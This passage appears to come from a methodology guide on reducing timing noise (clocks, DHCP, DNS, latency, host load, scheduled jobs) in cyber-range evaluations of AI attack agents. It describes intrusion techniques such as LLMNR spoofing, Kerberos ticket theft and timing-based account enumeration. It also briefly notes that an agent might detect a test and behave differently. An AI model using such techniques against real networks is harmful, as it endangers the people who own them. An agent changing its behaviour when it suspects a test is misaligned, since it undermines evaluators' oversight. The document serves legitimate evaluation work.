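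Runs from the same memory snapshot can differ depending on the snapshot's age, because it includes the Kerberos tickets of everyone who was logged on. Suppose an administrator logged on just before the evaluators took the snapshot. If they restore it two hours later and correct the clocks, the administrator's ten-hour ticket has eight hours left. If they restore it the next day, the ticket has already expired, and an attack that depends on stealing it will fail until Windows obtains a new one.

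### Ways to pin the time

The least intrusive method is to put one time source inside the range for each forest's PDC emulator, the Linux machines and the attacker's machine to follow. Kerberos still works if all the clocks are wrong by the same amount. Firewalls between network segments have to let NTP traffic through, and each machine should have only one program correcting its clock, because VMware warns that two can make conflicting changes. For example, NTP may set a slow clock to the right time while the hypervisor is still delivering extra ticks, which pushes the clock ahead. Microsoft notes that Hyper-V machines have at least two time sources to choose from, the host and NTP, so they need particular attention.

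After a snapshot is restored, a shared time source may not correct the clocks quickly, because Windows can wait a long time between requests. Evaluators can instead force synchronization before the run. They should correct the domain controllers first, then the members and the attacker's machine, and start the agent only after measuring the clocks to confirm that they agree. If the snapshot is more than 48 hours old, they have to set the PDC emulator's clock directly or raise its limit on time corrections. The jump in time leaves a gap in the logs, may expire tickets, and can trigger overdue scheduled jobs. Forcing synchronization before the run also doesn't correct clock errors caused by a later pause.

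The evaluators can also give every run the same fictitious start date. VMware's `rtc.startTime` setting starts a machine's hardware clock at a chosen time whenever the machine powers on. If a run starts from a memory snapshot, they can leave the old time in place. Using the same date is the most repeatable option, because certificates and saved tickets have the same remaining life in every run. But VMware Tools corrects the clock after several kinds of event, even with periodic synchronization turned off. VMware lists six settings that evaluators have to disable, and if they miss one, a machine's clock may jump to the present during the run.

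Time zones can also make clocks disagree. `rtc.startTime` converts the chosen time to the host's local time, which suits Windows, but Linux machines often read the hardware clock as UTC. On a host one hour ahead of UTC, such a Linux machine would start an hour ahead of the Windows machines, far outside the Kerberos tolerance. Setting all hosts and virtual machines to UTC avoids this.

A false date causes other problems. Certificates issued after that date don't work, and software licences may behave oddly. The range's logs no longer match the agent's transcript or the hypervisor's records, although evaluators can correct for a constant difference if they record it at the start. The agent may also notice the false date, for instance because its instructions contain the real one or because a program's build date is in the future. It might then conclude that it is in a test and behave differently.

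Intercepting a program's clock calls can give it a false date without changing the date for the rest of the machine. On Linux, a library such as libfaketime does this by returning a chosen time. This is useful for an old application with an expired certificate or licence. It usually doesn't work for programs that bypass the standard system library, and the program's log timestamps won't match those of other programs on the machine. It also can't set a false date for a whole Windows domain. Slowing or stopping time for all machines together requires control of the hypervisor.

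For most ranges, a shared time source and forced synchronization before each run are enough. A fixed date is worth the extra work mainly when the attack path depends on tickets saved in a snapshot. Otherwise, evaluators can correct the clocks and then have the relevant accounts log on again to get fresh tickets for every run. In either case, they should log the clock skew between machines throughout the run to see whether a failed logon followed a pause.

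Evaluators should keep the Kerberos clock tolerance and ticket lifetimes that a real company would have. Windows allows a tolerance of up to 99,999 minutes (about 69 days) and ticket lifetimes of up to 99,999 hours (more than 11 years). Settings this loose would prevent nearly all clock failures, but they would also remove obstacles that real intruders face. An intruder with a stolen ticket has limited time to use it, and the tolerance check stops the intruder from extending that time by changing a clock.

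Evaluators can usually remove accidental clock skew between the company's machines, since the known Kerberos techniques need clocks that agree. The attacker's machine may be an exception, because a real intruder's computer is outside the victim's time hierarchy. Its clock may be wrong, and the intruder has to notice this. To test that ability, evaluators can set the Kali machine's clock seven minutes off in some runs, chosen with a seed, and compare the results with those of the other runs.

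## DHCP and DNS timing

Most machines in a company get their addresses through DHCP and find each other by name through DNS. Both services are sensitive to small differences in startup time. The order in which machines request addresses can determine which address each one gets. If a machine looks up a server's name a second too early, the server can stay unreachable by name for minutes.

### Randomness in the DHCP exchange

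*Dynamic Host Configuration Protocol* (RFC 2131; Droms, 1997) defines how DHCP assigns addresses. A client broadcasts a message to find DHCP servers, and each server may offer it a free address. The client picks one offer and broadcasts its choice. The chosen server then records the assignment and confirms it. The client may use the address for a fixed period, the lease, and must renew the lease to keep the address longer.

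The DHCP standard adds random delays so that clients don't all send messages at once. A client should wait between 1 and 10 seconds before its first message. If it gets no answer, it should try again after 4 seconds, then double the delay for each further attempt up to 64 seconds, randomly varying each delay by up to a second either way. By default, it first tries to renew its lease halfway through, and the timing of this attempt should also vary slightly.

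Retransmission can turn a small delay into a large one. A client that sends its first message at second 0 repeats it at about seconds 4, 12, 28 and 60. If the DHCP server becomes ready at second 10, the client gets its address at about second 12, but if the server becomes ready four seconds later, the client waits until about second 28. If the server becomes ready between those two times, the jitter alone can determine which retry succeeds. Some Linux machines give themselves a temporary address while they wait. The client dhcpcd starts doing this after five seconds by default, according to Arch Linux's *dhcpcd.conf* (2025). Such an address works only within the local network segment, so a service that starts then may be unable to reach anything it needs.

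Variation in renewal times rarely matters. In systemd's *sd-dhcp-client*, it is at most one second either way. Lease length matters more, because a renewal makes Windows check its network type again and can correct the wrong firewall profile described earlier. A Windows DHCP server grants eight-day leases by default, so the first renewal comes after 96 hours, which is also the longest a Zero Energy run could have lasted. With an eight-hour lease, the first renewal comes after four hours.

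### Clients that skip the startup wait

Many current clients no longer wait 1 to 10 seconds. dhcpcd's *dhcp.c* picks a delay between 0 and 2 seconds. The Internet Systems Consortium's older client, dhclient, used to wait up to 5 seconds, but ISC changed the default to 0 because the wait slowed startup. The developer who added an optional delay to systemd's client in 2014 left it off by default, also for speed. Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, kept the full wait in version 2.5.0, according to the Zephyr Project's *CONFIG_NET_DHCPV4_INITIAL_DELAY_MAX*. Windows has its own client, so evaluators should capture its traffic over several boots to see how it behaves on their images.

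Suppose two clients start d seconds apart and both follow the standard. The first waits X seconds and the second waits Y, each uniform between 1 and 10. The second client sends its message first if X > Y + d. All pairs of waits form a square with sides of 9, and the pairs that reverse the order form a right triangle in one corner with legs of 9 − d. The probability of a reversal is therefore

(9 − d)² / (2 × 9²) = (9 − d)² / 162

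for gaps of up to 9 seconds. It is 50% if the clients start together, about 30% if they start two seconds apart, and about 10% at five seconds. With dhcpcd's shorter wait, the formula becomes (2 − d)² / 8, which gives 12.5% at one second and zero from two seconds on.

Boot times also vary, so the order can change even with the wait turned off. If the gap between two machines' boot times is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of two seconds, the order reverses in about 16% of boots.

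### How the server chooses an address

According to Droms, a server should first give a client its current address, then its previous one if that is free, then any valid address the client requests, and only then a new one from the pool. An emulated network that keeps its lease records between runs will therefore usually assign the same addresses again. A network built from scratch has no lease records, so the addresses it assigns depend on how the server picks from the pool.

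Some DHCP servers assign the next free address, so the order in which requests arrive determines which client gets which address. If ten identical workstations start together and each waits an independent random time before sending its request, all 3,628,800 orders are equally likely. Other servers, including dnsmasq in its default mode, use the client's hardware address (the identifier of its network card) to compute where in the pool to start looking for a free address. Arrival order then matters only if two clients would get the same address, because the later one is given a different address.

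With ten clients and a pool of 100 addresses, the chance of at least one such collision is about 37% if the hashes are evenly spread. But a given set of hardware addresses produces the same collisions, if any, in every run. Hashing therefore gives nearly repeatable IP addresses if the virtual machines keep their hardware addresses. If the hypervisor generates new hardware addresses for every copy, hashing gives a different set of IP addresses in every run.

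Cloning can also cause a problem because DHCP clients may identify themselves by something other than the hardware address. Arch Linux's manual warns administrators not to copy dhcpcd's stored identifier to other machines. With some combinations of client and server, the server can treat two clones as one machine and offer both the same address.

A different address can change when the agent gets to a machine, but it doesn't make the machine harder to attack. Scanning tools usually list machines in address order, so an agent that works down the list will try the vulnerable server second in one run and ninth in another. This mostly affects time and cost when the agent has a generous budget, but it can determine whether the agent succeeds when the budget is tight.

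### An experiment that changed only the addresses

*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attackers depend on familiar addresses. It used NetSecGame, a simulator that runs no real operating systems. Agents in it choose among five types of action, such as scanning a network or exploiting a service.

The scenario has a client network and a server network, each with five machines. An agent starts on a random client machine and has 100 steps to find certain data on a server and send it to a machine on the internet. The researchers made six versions that differ only in machine and subnet addresses. They trained the learning agents on five versions and tested all the agents on the sixth.

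The agents fall into several types:

- DQN and DDQN agents learn by trial and error how valuable each action is. The DDQN agent reads a numerical encoding of the full network description, including the addresses.
- The conceptual agent also learns by trial and error, but it replaces addresses with roles, such as an internal machine with a certain open port.
- MAML and Reptile agents learn to adapt quickly, and they may practise on the new network before the test.
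- ReAct prompts a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to choose each action without any training on the task. In LLM-BERT, the same model analyses the situation and smaller trained models choose the action.

| Agent | Success with familiar addresses | Success with new addresses |
|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 100% | 0% |
| DQN, one memory | 25.2% | 2.1% |
| DQN, extra memory for successes | 35.4% | 2.5% |
| LLM-BERT | 52.2% | 51.6% |
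| ReAct | – | 95.1% |
| Conceptual | – | 65.5% |
| MAML | – | 40.0% |
| Random actions | – | 6.0% |
| Reptile | – | 2.8% |

A dash means the study gives no directly comparable figure for that agent. Four of the conceptual agent's five training runs ended when it reached 95% success, so its success rate probably fell by about 30 percentage points, even though it never used the addresses.

The DDQN agent's collapse looks like the clearest case of memorization. Encodings of the same network under four sets of addresses formed four separate clusters, so the agent had little chance of recognizing a familiar situation. But the paper contradicts itself about this agent, because a later passage reports zero success on a familiar network.

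The DQN results are also hard to interpret. These agents' inputs do not include the addresses, and the familiar score comes from agents trained and tested on one network, while the new score comes from agents trained on five. Some of the drop may therefore come from learning five networks at once.

For evaluators of language-model agents, the most relevant result is LLM-BERT's, whose score fell by only 0.6 points on new addresses. That test had 250 attempts. If the other test had about as many, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. ReAct scored 95%, which shows that a language model can do well on addresses it has had no practice with.

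Ondřej and colleagues report substantial variability across five training versions with different address plans, collecting between 142 and 199 successful attempts from each. If every version had the same number of attempts, the success rate on the worst was about 71% of that on the best. Their likely explanation, which they didn't test separately, is that new addresses change the order in which options appear in ReAct's prompt, and that this affects which options it notices early on. On a real range, the order of scan results could have the same effect, but its size can't be measured in a simulator without DHCP, DNS or network delays.

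### Cached names and cached failures

A DNS answer comes with a time-to-live, the number of seconds for which other machines may cache and reuse it. Windows machines normally register their own names and addresses in the domain's DNS, with a default time-to-live of 20 minutes. The DHCP client dhcpcd by default asks the DHCP server to register them instead. If two workstations swap addresses between boots, a cached answer or an old DNS record can direct an agent to the wrong machine until the cached answer expires or the machine registers again. A Kerberos logon to the wrong machine fails because the domain controller encrypts each service ticket for the machine the client named.

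DNS servers also cache failures. Under RFC 2308, the standard for caching these failures, a server may reuse a "no such name" answer for a period set by the administrator of the zone (the part of the naming system that one set of servers is responsible for). The standard describes one to three hours as a sensible default limit. A server that fails to get any proper answer may cache that failure for at most five minutes.

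A Windows client caches a failed lookup for 5 seconds, but a Windows DNS server that forwards queries to another server can cache a "no such name" answer for up to 15 minutes by default. The longer caching matters in a range like Zero Energy, where each of the three forests may have its own DNS servers.

Suppose a file server called archive, in the research forest, registers its name 60 seconds after boot. At second 50, a backup program in the corporate forest looks up that name. The corporate DNS server forwards the query, receives a reply that the name doesn't exist, and caches that reply until second 950. The evaluators start the agent at second 300. At second 400, the agent finds the name archive in a configuration file on a corporate workstation and looks it up through the same DNS server. The agent gets "no such name" even though the file server has been running for more than five minutes.

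In another run, the backup program starts at second 61 and the agent finds the server immediately. In the first run, the agent may conclude that the name is left over from a retired machine and never try it again, so its false belief can last many hours after the cached answer expires.

The effect of a cached DNS failure depends on how often it occurs and how many other routes the agent has. In a hypothetical case where the failure is cached in half of all runs, and the agent succeeds in 40% of those runs and 70% of the others, caching accounts for about 9% of the variance in success (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.0225, out of 0.2475). An agent that also scans addresses could find the server without its name, which would reduce the effect.

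In a domain with several DNS servers, workstations that use different servers can get different answers to the same query during the first minutes after a boot. This happens because Active Directory has to copy DNS records between domain controllers, and a Windows DNS server by default checks its local copy for changes only every three minutes.

DNS servers may also rotate the order in which they list a name's addresses. Many programs use the first address, so the machine an agent contacts can depend on how many queries the server answered before the agent's. If a name points to two web servers and only one lacks a patch, the agent may find the weakness immediately or miss it until it tries the other address.

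### Asking the neighbours

When DNS can't resolve a short name such as archive, Windows can ask all the machines on the same network segment. It can use Link-Local Multicast Name Resolution (LLMNR), multicast DNS and the older NetBIOS for this. A machine that recognizes its own name replies with its address.

LLMNR and multicast DNS also include deliberate delays. RFC 4795, the LLMNR specification, recommends that machines delay each query and each response by a random time of up to 100 milliseconds, although a machine that has confirmed its name is unique may respond immediately. For multicast DNS, RFC 6762 specifies a delay of 20 to 120 milliseconds when several machines might answer. A machine that alone owns the name should normally reply within 10 milliseconds.

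Attackers use the fallback protocols to intercept credentials. LLMNR doesn't verify who is answering, so an intruder's machine can claim any name. The victim then connects to that machine and may try to log on, which gives the intruder data they can use to guess the password offline or log on elsewhere as the victim. MITRE, a US non-profit, lists this technique in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attacks observed in practice.

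The attack needs a failed DNS lookup, a fallback protocol that is turned on, and a victim on the same segment. The random delays matter only if a real machine also answers. If that machine waits a random time, uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 milliseconds, and the attacker answers after 30 milliseconds, the attacker is first 70% of the time. Often no real machine answers, because the user mistyped the name or the server no longer exists. How often this happens depends mainly on how the range's simulated users behave.

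Cached failures can also make such an attack easier. If a workstation looks up the file server by its short name while DNS still has the "no such name" answer cached, it may send the query to other machines on the local network, including one that the agent controls. The same startup fault can therefore prevent the agent from finding a server in one run and give it a password to crack in another.

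Microsoft announced in 2022 that it planned to phase out LLMNR and NetBIOS name resolution in favour of multicast DNS, but Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 still ship with LLMNR and multicast DNS turned on. Many companies disable LLMNR through Group Policy, and later updates may change the defaults, so evaluators should check the settings on the images they use. They should also test whether the virtual network delivers multicast messages. Many public cloud networks don't, so attacks that depend on multicast may fail in every run there even if each Windows machine has the right settings.

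### What to fix and what to leave working

An address reservation makes the DHCP server always give a particular client the same address. This removes the effect of arrival order, as long as the virtual machines keep the same hardware addresses or client identifiers. It reduces realism very little, because companies commonly use reservations or fixed addresses for servers and printers.

Evaluators could configure every address by hand and remove DHCP, but then some known attacks would no longer work. Droms warns that someone can easily set up an unauthorized DHCP server and send clients false DNS server addresses. This attack needs clients that request their addresses through DHCP, and its success may depend on which server's offer arrives first. Evaluators can keep the attack possible by reserving addresses on the genuine DHCP server instead.

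However, an agent can memorize a fixed address plan, just as it can memorize fixed passwords. If transcripts from earlier runs get into a model's training data, the agent may be able to target the important server before it scans anything. NetSecGame shows how heavily agents trained on a few networks might depend on memorized addresses. To avoid this, evaluators can generate the address plan from a seed before each run, then generate the DHCP reservations, DNS records and firewall rules from the plan. This takes more work if applications store addresses in their own settings. Running a complete attack with a solution script is a good way to find any addresses the evaluators missed.

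Evaluators can turn off the client's random startup wait where the software allows, because no known technique depends on it. In dhcpcd, the `nodelay` setting does this. In *dhcp*, Patterson (2026) proposed further settings for the same client, including one that removes the jitter from retransmissions. Patterson argues that the standard's long delays suit congested networks, whereas DHCP servers in virtual environments typically answer within milliseconds once they are ready. Even without these settings, retransmissions are rare if the DHCP server starts before its clients.

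Static DNS records for the main servers prevent failures caused by late registration. These records need to come from the same seeded plan as the DHCP reservations, or they will point to the wrong machines. Evaluators should still let other machines register dynamically, so that the test allows attacks that abuse this feature. By default, ordinary domain accounts can add new names to a DNS zone stored in Active Directory.

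Flushing the DNS caches just before the agent starts removes cached lookup failures, but only if the evaluators do it in the right order. They should first check that every important name has the correct record on every DNS server, then flush the servers' caches, then the clients'. If they flush the clients first, the clients can pick up an old failure again from a server.

Empty caches are unrealistic, however. The cache of a workstation in use all morning contains the names of recently visited servers, which an intruder can read to learn about the network. Evaluators can refill the caches after the flush by having each machine look up a suitable list of names, and can vary the lists between runs with a seed. Entries expire, so ordinary activity has to keep the caches filled during a long run.

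Evaluators shouldn't remove every failed lookup or turn off the fallback protocols just to make runs more alike, since the known interception attacks depend on both. If the fictional company would have disabled LLMNR, the range should disable it in every run. Otherwise the protocols should stay on, with failed lookups for mistyped and retired names occurring at seeded times. The protocols' internal delays of a few dozen milliseconds can stay random, because they affect few attacks and evaluators would have to modify the operating system to control them.

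A log of address assignments and DNS answers makes the remaining differences visible. When an agent reports that a server doesn't exist, a reviewer can check the log for a DNS answer to that effect.

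## Network latency, host load and timeouts

Machines in a range usually answer each other in well under a millisecond. An answer that takes ten times as long rarely matters unless the delay exceeds a timeout, which is how long a program waits for an answer before it resends the request or gives up. A server that answers slightly too late looks the same to the agent as one that doesn't exist.

### Where delays come from

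When two virtual machines share a physical server, or host, the hypervisor's virtual switch copies packets from one to the other without sending them over a cable. A round trip (a message and its answer) typically takes a few tenths of a millisecond. Packets between network segments also pass through a virtual firewall, which takes time to inspect them.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip between offices 1,000 kilometres apart takes at least 10 milliseconds. About 30 milliseconds is more realistic, because cables don't run straight and routers add delay. If a range emulates both offices on one host, round trips between them are about a hundred times faster than this unless the evaluators add delay.

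Delays caused by load on the host are less regular. The virtual machines' processors often outnumber the physical ones, so some have to wait when many have work to do. In the simplest model of a queue, the average response time is the time on an idle processor divided by 1 − u, where u is the fraction of time the processor is busy. A logon that takes 10 milliseconds on an idle processor would average 20 at 50% load, 100 at 90% and 200 at 95%. Real hypervisors share processors in more complicated ways, but their delays also grow steeply near full load. A memory shortage can be worse, because the host may move part of a virtual machine's memory to disk.

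Some of the load can come from other ranges on the same host, for example when another agent scans its whole network at full speed. Runs that share a host are then not independent. If the outcomes of twelve runs have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the variance of their average is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1 times that of independent runs, and a standard error that assumes independence is about 30% too small.

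The program that runs the agent is often outside the range and sends commands to the attacker's machine through a tunnel. If the tunnel adds 100 milliseconds per command, 5,000 commands take about eight minutes longer, which is little in a run that lasts many hours. The tunnel doesn't change how fast the attacker's machine can reach its targets, but a dropped connection can end the run.

### How TCP reacts to a lost packet

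Most services in a company network, including websites and file sharing, use TCP, a protocol that resends any data the other side doesn't acknowledge in time. To open a connection, a machine sends a short request called a SYN. Under the standard, RFC 6298 (Paxson, Allman and colleagues, 2011, *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer*), the machine should wait one second for a reply before resending the SYN, and double the wait after every failure. If the network drops one SYN, the connection opens 1 second late. Two lost SYNs delay it by 1 + 2 = 3 seconds, and three delay it by 7. A tool that gives up after five seconds can therefore cope with two losses but not three.

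On an open connection, the sender calculates the wait from the round trips it has measured:

wait = average round trip + max(clock resolution, 4 × average deviation)

After the first measurement, the sender sets the deviation to half the round trip. If the clock is precise enough, a round trip of 0.3 milliseconds gives a wait of 0.3 + 4 × 0.15 = 0.9 milliseconds, but the standard recommends rounding anything below one second up to one second. Many systems use a lower minimum. A contributor to Haiku, an open-source operating system, gave Linux and FreeBSD as examples and kept Haiku's minimum at 200 milliseconds. Even 200 milliseconds is more than 600 times the usual round trip on one host, so round trips can become a hundred times longer without making TCP resend anything.

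Lost packets are also rare on most networks. In connection records from two research institutes, a university and a conference, mostly from 2004 to 2010, Paxson and colleagues found SYN retransmission rates of 0.03% to roughly 2%. The higher rates came from one of the institutes and from the university's wireless network. A virtual switch drops almost no packets unless a queue overflows, so an emulated network without artificial loss should have a rate near or below 0.03%.

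Even without packet loss, delay can also make a task time out if the task needs many round trips. Suppose an agent copies 5,000 small files from a server, and each file takes four round trips. The total wait is 6 seconds at 0.3 milliseconds per round trip, but 10 minutes at 30 milliseconds. A tool with a five-minute limit would therefore succeed when the agent and server are in the same office and fail when they are in different offices.

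### A service that the scan misses

A port scan is more sensitive to packet loss than an ordinary connection, because a scanner often sets its own short timeouts and retries only once or twice. An open port answers the scanner's probe, and a closed one normally replies with a refusal. But many firewalls discard unwanted packets without replying, so a scanner that gets no answer can't tell whether a packet was lost or a firewall discarded it.

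Suppose the network drops 1% of packets in each direction. A probe then fails with probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, because either the probe or its answer can disappear. With one retry, the scanner misses an open port only if both attempts fail, which has probability 0.0199² ≈ 0.0004. If the network has 50 open ports, the chance of missing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0004)⁵⁰ ≈ 2%

Without the retry it would be 63%. In twelve runs with one such scan each, the chance that at least one scan misses a port is about 21%.

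Most of these misses are harmless because the agent doesn't need the port. But suppose the missing port belongs to the web interface of a backup server that stores an administrator's password. The scan lists the server with only file sharing open, so the agent writes in its notes that the server has nothing useful and starts guessing employees' passwords instead. When the transcript becomes too long for the model, the surrounding program replaces the older part with a summary that may keep the conclusion but omit the scan it came from. As with a cached DNS failure, the mistake can last for the rest of the run.

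The chance of missing that port is 0.04%, or about one scan in 2,500, so independent packet loss explains almost none of the variance between runs. Stalls are a more plausible cause because they can block both the probe and its retry. If the firewall's virtual machine waits two seconds for a processor and its queue overflows, a scanner that retries after one second can lose both packets for every port it first tests during the first second of the wait.

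In a hypothetical case where such a stall hides the port in 5% of runs and lowers the agent's success rate in those runs from 70% to 30%, it accounts for about 3.5% of the variance in success. The effect would be smaller for an agent that scans again before giving up on a server.

### Adding delay and loss with netem

Evaluators can imitate a slower network with netem, a Linux kernel emulator that delays packets as they leave a network interface. To get a 30-millisecond round trip between two offices, they can add 15 milliseconds in each direction on a virtual router. It's better to do this on a machine the agent can't reach, since an agent with administrator rights there could turn the delay off.

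*tc-netem(8)* (Ludovici and Pfeifer, 2011), the manual page, also describes jitter and several patterns of loss. Packets can disappear independently or in bursts, with the link switching at random between a good state and a bad one. Jitter can change the order of packets. In the manual's example, one packet is delayed by 100 milliseconds and another, sent a millisecond later, by 50, so the second arrives first. The kernel's timers limit the precision of these delays.

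netem can also cause loss that nobody asked for. It stores delayed packets in a queue and drops new ones when the queue is full. With a delay of 100 milliseconds and room for 1,000 packets, this happens above 10,000 packets a second, which a fast scan can reach. Evaluators should set the queue limit high enough for the fastest traffic they expect.

In *netem*, Michel (2023) proposed a seed option so that developers could reproduce bugs and performance tests. The option became part of Linux 6.6, which came out in October 2023, according to the Linux news site LWN. The program that configures netem must also be recent enough to support the option. *Merge branch 'netem-use-a-seeded-prng-for-loss-and-corruption-events'* (Kicinski) records an example from Michel in which netem, with the seed 42424242 and 10% loss, always drops the 5th, 12th and 24th of 25 packets.

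The seed therefore fixes the positions of the lost packets, not their contents. Suppose the seed drops the 12th packet, which in one run is the scanner's probe to the backup server. If the agent makes one extra DNS query beforehand in the next run, the probe becomes the 13th packet and arrives, and the packet before it is lost instead. Background traffic from Windows machines also shifts the count, so even a scripted attacker would lose different packets from run to run. Two agents with the same seed soon lose different packets too, which removes most of the precision that seeding usually adds to a comparison.

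The source code, Hemminger and Boie's *sch netem*, reveals more exceptions:

- The manual mentions only loss and corruption, but jitter, duplication and reordering use the same sequence of random numbers. Turning on jitter therefore changes which packets a given seed drops.
- netem chooses the damaged bit in a corrupted packet without the seed. With the correlation setting, which makes each random value depend on the previous one, the starting value is also unseeded.
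- If evaluators change a setting during a run without giving the seed again, netem picks a new one.

The kernel reports the seed in use even if it chose the seed itself, so evaluators can at least record it. Giving each link its own netem queue prevents a scan in one office from shifting the losses in another. To make every agent meet an outage at the same moment, evaluators can draw its start and end times from a seed and have a script block the link for that period. Agents will still be doing different things when the outage starts, but extra packets will not change its timing.

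### Host resources in coding benchmarks

Two groups have measured how much the test machine's resources affect AI agents' scores. Both studied coding and terminal tasks, not intrusion, so their figures can't be assumed to apply to cyber ranges.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared six resource settings for the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. The strictest setting limited each container to the task's recommended memory and processor time, and stopped it if it needed more, even briefly. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under this setting and 2.1% with three times the recommended resources. The change in score was within the noise, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway.

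Without limits, the error rate fell to 0.5% and the score was 6 percentage points higher than under the strictest setting (p < 0.01). Almost 4 of those points came from going from threefold to unlimited resources, much more than the drop in errors can explain. The agent could now use methods that had needed too many resources, such as installing large software packages. Extra resources thus made the test more reliable up to a point, and beyond that made it easier. On SWE-bench, whose coding tasks need less memory, Anthropic found that five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, over 227 problems with ten attempts each.

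Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, removed both the memory and time limits from Terminal-Bench 2. They ran 13 models five times under each setting and reported a gain of roughly 5 to 10 points, mostly from a few tasks that kept timing out. However, individual models' gains ranged from 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 11.9 for GPT-5.2, with an average of 5.6 and six models below 5. Because both limits changed at once, the experiment can't separate the effect of time from that of memory.

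The limits also change how models compare. With limits, GPT-5.2 scored 62.7% and Gemini 3 Flash 63.6%, which is a tie given margins of error of about 4.5 points. Without them, GPT-5.2 led by 8 points. Using the same tight limits for every agent can therefore disadvantage those that rely more on slow or memory-intensive methods.

Gupta and colleagues saw in the logs that agents lost time to slow answers and retries from the model provider, and to slow downloads when several projects shared one machine's network bandwidth. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of the model provider's delays, but didn't measure the effect.

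Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on a coding benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. A poor choice of resource limits can therefore shift a score by as much as repeating the test does, but in the same direction every time.

A time limit on the whole run may matter less in a range like Zero Energy, where runs could last for days, although RangeFactory's one-hour limit is closer to the conditions of these benchmarks. The time limit on each command is more likely to cause problems. Suppose the agent tests a list of likely passwords against a password hash, which takes eight minutes on an idle processor. If the program running the agent stops every command after ten minutes, the agent finds the password on a quiet host but not on one that gives it half the processor time. It may then conclude that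 the password wasn't on the list.

### Reducing the effect of load

Reserving memory is the simplest precaution. The host can guarantee each virtual machine its full share without making the network less realistic, because a company's server also has a fixed amount of memory. For containers, Anthropic recommends a guaranteed amount and a separate, higher limit, close enough together that the difference in scores between them is within the noise. Reserving processors also prevents most waiting, but it costs more because many virtual machines are idle most of the time. If evaluators can reserve processors for only some machines, they should start with the attacker's machine, the domain controllers and the firewalls, since a stall in one of these affects the most steps.

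Running fewer ranges per host reduces all contention, including disk contention, which processor reservations don't address. Evaluators can find a suitable number by running one, two, four and eight copies of the range on a host and timing the same logons, scans and file transfers in each. The slowest times are more useful than the average, because only rare long delays reach a timeout. During the real test, evaluators can log how long virtual machines wait for a processor and check whether commands fail when those waits peak. Virtual time, in which the machines' clocks stop while they wait, would prevent host load from causing timeouts, but it requires a specialised hypervisor.

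Generous time limits on the agent's commands are easy to set and probably prevent more false failures than any change to the network. Benchmark maintainers have moved toward longer limits. In a May 2026 revision, Terminal-Bench (2026) reported eight tasks with too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Version 4.0 later gave every task eight hours, and the strongest models now rarely or never run out of time. With long limits, a command that hangs can waste hours of a run, so the agent should be able to stop it or continue with other work. When a command times out, the agent needs to be told. Gupta and colleagues' program returns the command's status and any partial output after a timeout, which lets the model distinguish an unfinished search from an unsuccessful one.

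As with ticket lifetimes, evaluators should leave the timeouts in the company's own software at their normal values, because longer timeouts could keep open sessions that would otherwise close.

A fixed delay between emulated offices makes the range more realistic and more repeatable. An extra 2 milliseconds from load makes a 0.3-millisecond local round trip almost eight times as long, but lengthens a 30-millisecond round trip by only 7%. Random loss is harder to justify on these links, because few known techniques need it and the seed can't control which packets disappear. A seeded outage tests whether an agent recovers from a failed connection, and the outage doesn't disturb the rest of the run.

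### Attacks that measure response times

Some attacks get information from how long a system takes to respond. For example, a login page may check the password only if the account exists, so it takes slightly longer to respond to real usernames than to invented ones. An attacker can compare average response times to find out which employees have accounts.

A fixed network delay doesn't affect this comparison because it's the same for every request, but jitter does. If the difference is d and individual response times have a standard deviation of s, the attacker needs about 2 × (3s/d)² requests per name for the difference to be three times its standard error. When d is 5 milliseconds and s is 10 milliseconds, the attacker needs 72 requests. With the same d, one request is enough on an idle host where s is 1 millisecond, but an overloaded host where s is 50 milliseconds requires 1,800, which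 might trigger an alarm or lock the account.

In other attacks, the intruder makes a database pause for several seconds whenever a guess about its contents is correct. Ordinary jitter is too small to hide such a pause, but a stall on the host can look like one and lead the agent to accept a wrong guess.

If the attack path includes this kind of technique, evaluators should add realistic jitter on the link to that server and keep the host lightly loaded. The individual delays can stay random, because the attacker averages over many of them, but their spread should be the same in every run.

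## Scheduled tasks, simulated users and automated defenders

On a company's network, machines check for updates, copy files to a backup server and apply new settings, while employees log on, read mail and open documents. A range needs simulated users, which are programs that perform the employees' activities, and evaluators have to decide when each activity on the network happens. The timing can determine the outcome of a run, because an intruder often can't take the next step until a user or a scheduled job has done something.

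### Jobs with built-in randomness

Linux machines usually start recurring jobs with cron or systemd timers. According to the systemd manual, a timer can follow the calendar, such as every day at 02:00, or count from an event, such as the machine's last boot. By default, the job starts within a minute after its scheduled time, at a point that differs between machines but stays the same on each one. The `RandomizedDelaySec=` setting adds a longer random delay, which systemd redraws before every repetition so that many jobs don't start together.

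With `FixedRandomDelay=`, systemd instead calculates the delay from the machine's ID, a user ID and the timer's name. Evaluators can therefore use the machine ID as a seed. Keeping the same ID gives the same delay in every run, and generating the ID from a recorded number lets them vary the delay and still reproduce it. If they clone ten servers without changing the ID, all ten start the job at the same moment.

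Memory snapshots incidentally make some of this randomness repeatable. systemd draws each random delay in advance, so a snapshot already contains the next one. Every run from that snapshot has the same first delay, but later delays can differ. A clock correction can also trigger overdue jobs. Each should run only once, however many times it came due, because systemd handles calendar jobs that way when a machine wakes from sleep.

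Some versions of cron have a similar setting, RANDOM_DELAY. Wolf reported in *RANDOM_DELAY in crontab maps to wrong property AccuracySec* that a program for converting cron jobs into systemd timers mistakenly translated it into a setting that groups jobs together instead of one that spreads them out. The developers have fixed this, but an old image may have steadier timing than its configuration suggests.

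Windows Task Scheduler can add a random delay to a task, start a missed task as soon as possible, or wait until the machine is idle. The idle condition makes a task's timing depend on the simulated users and the agent, since either can keep the machine busy.

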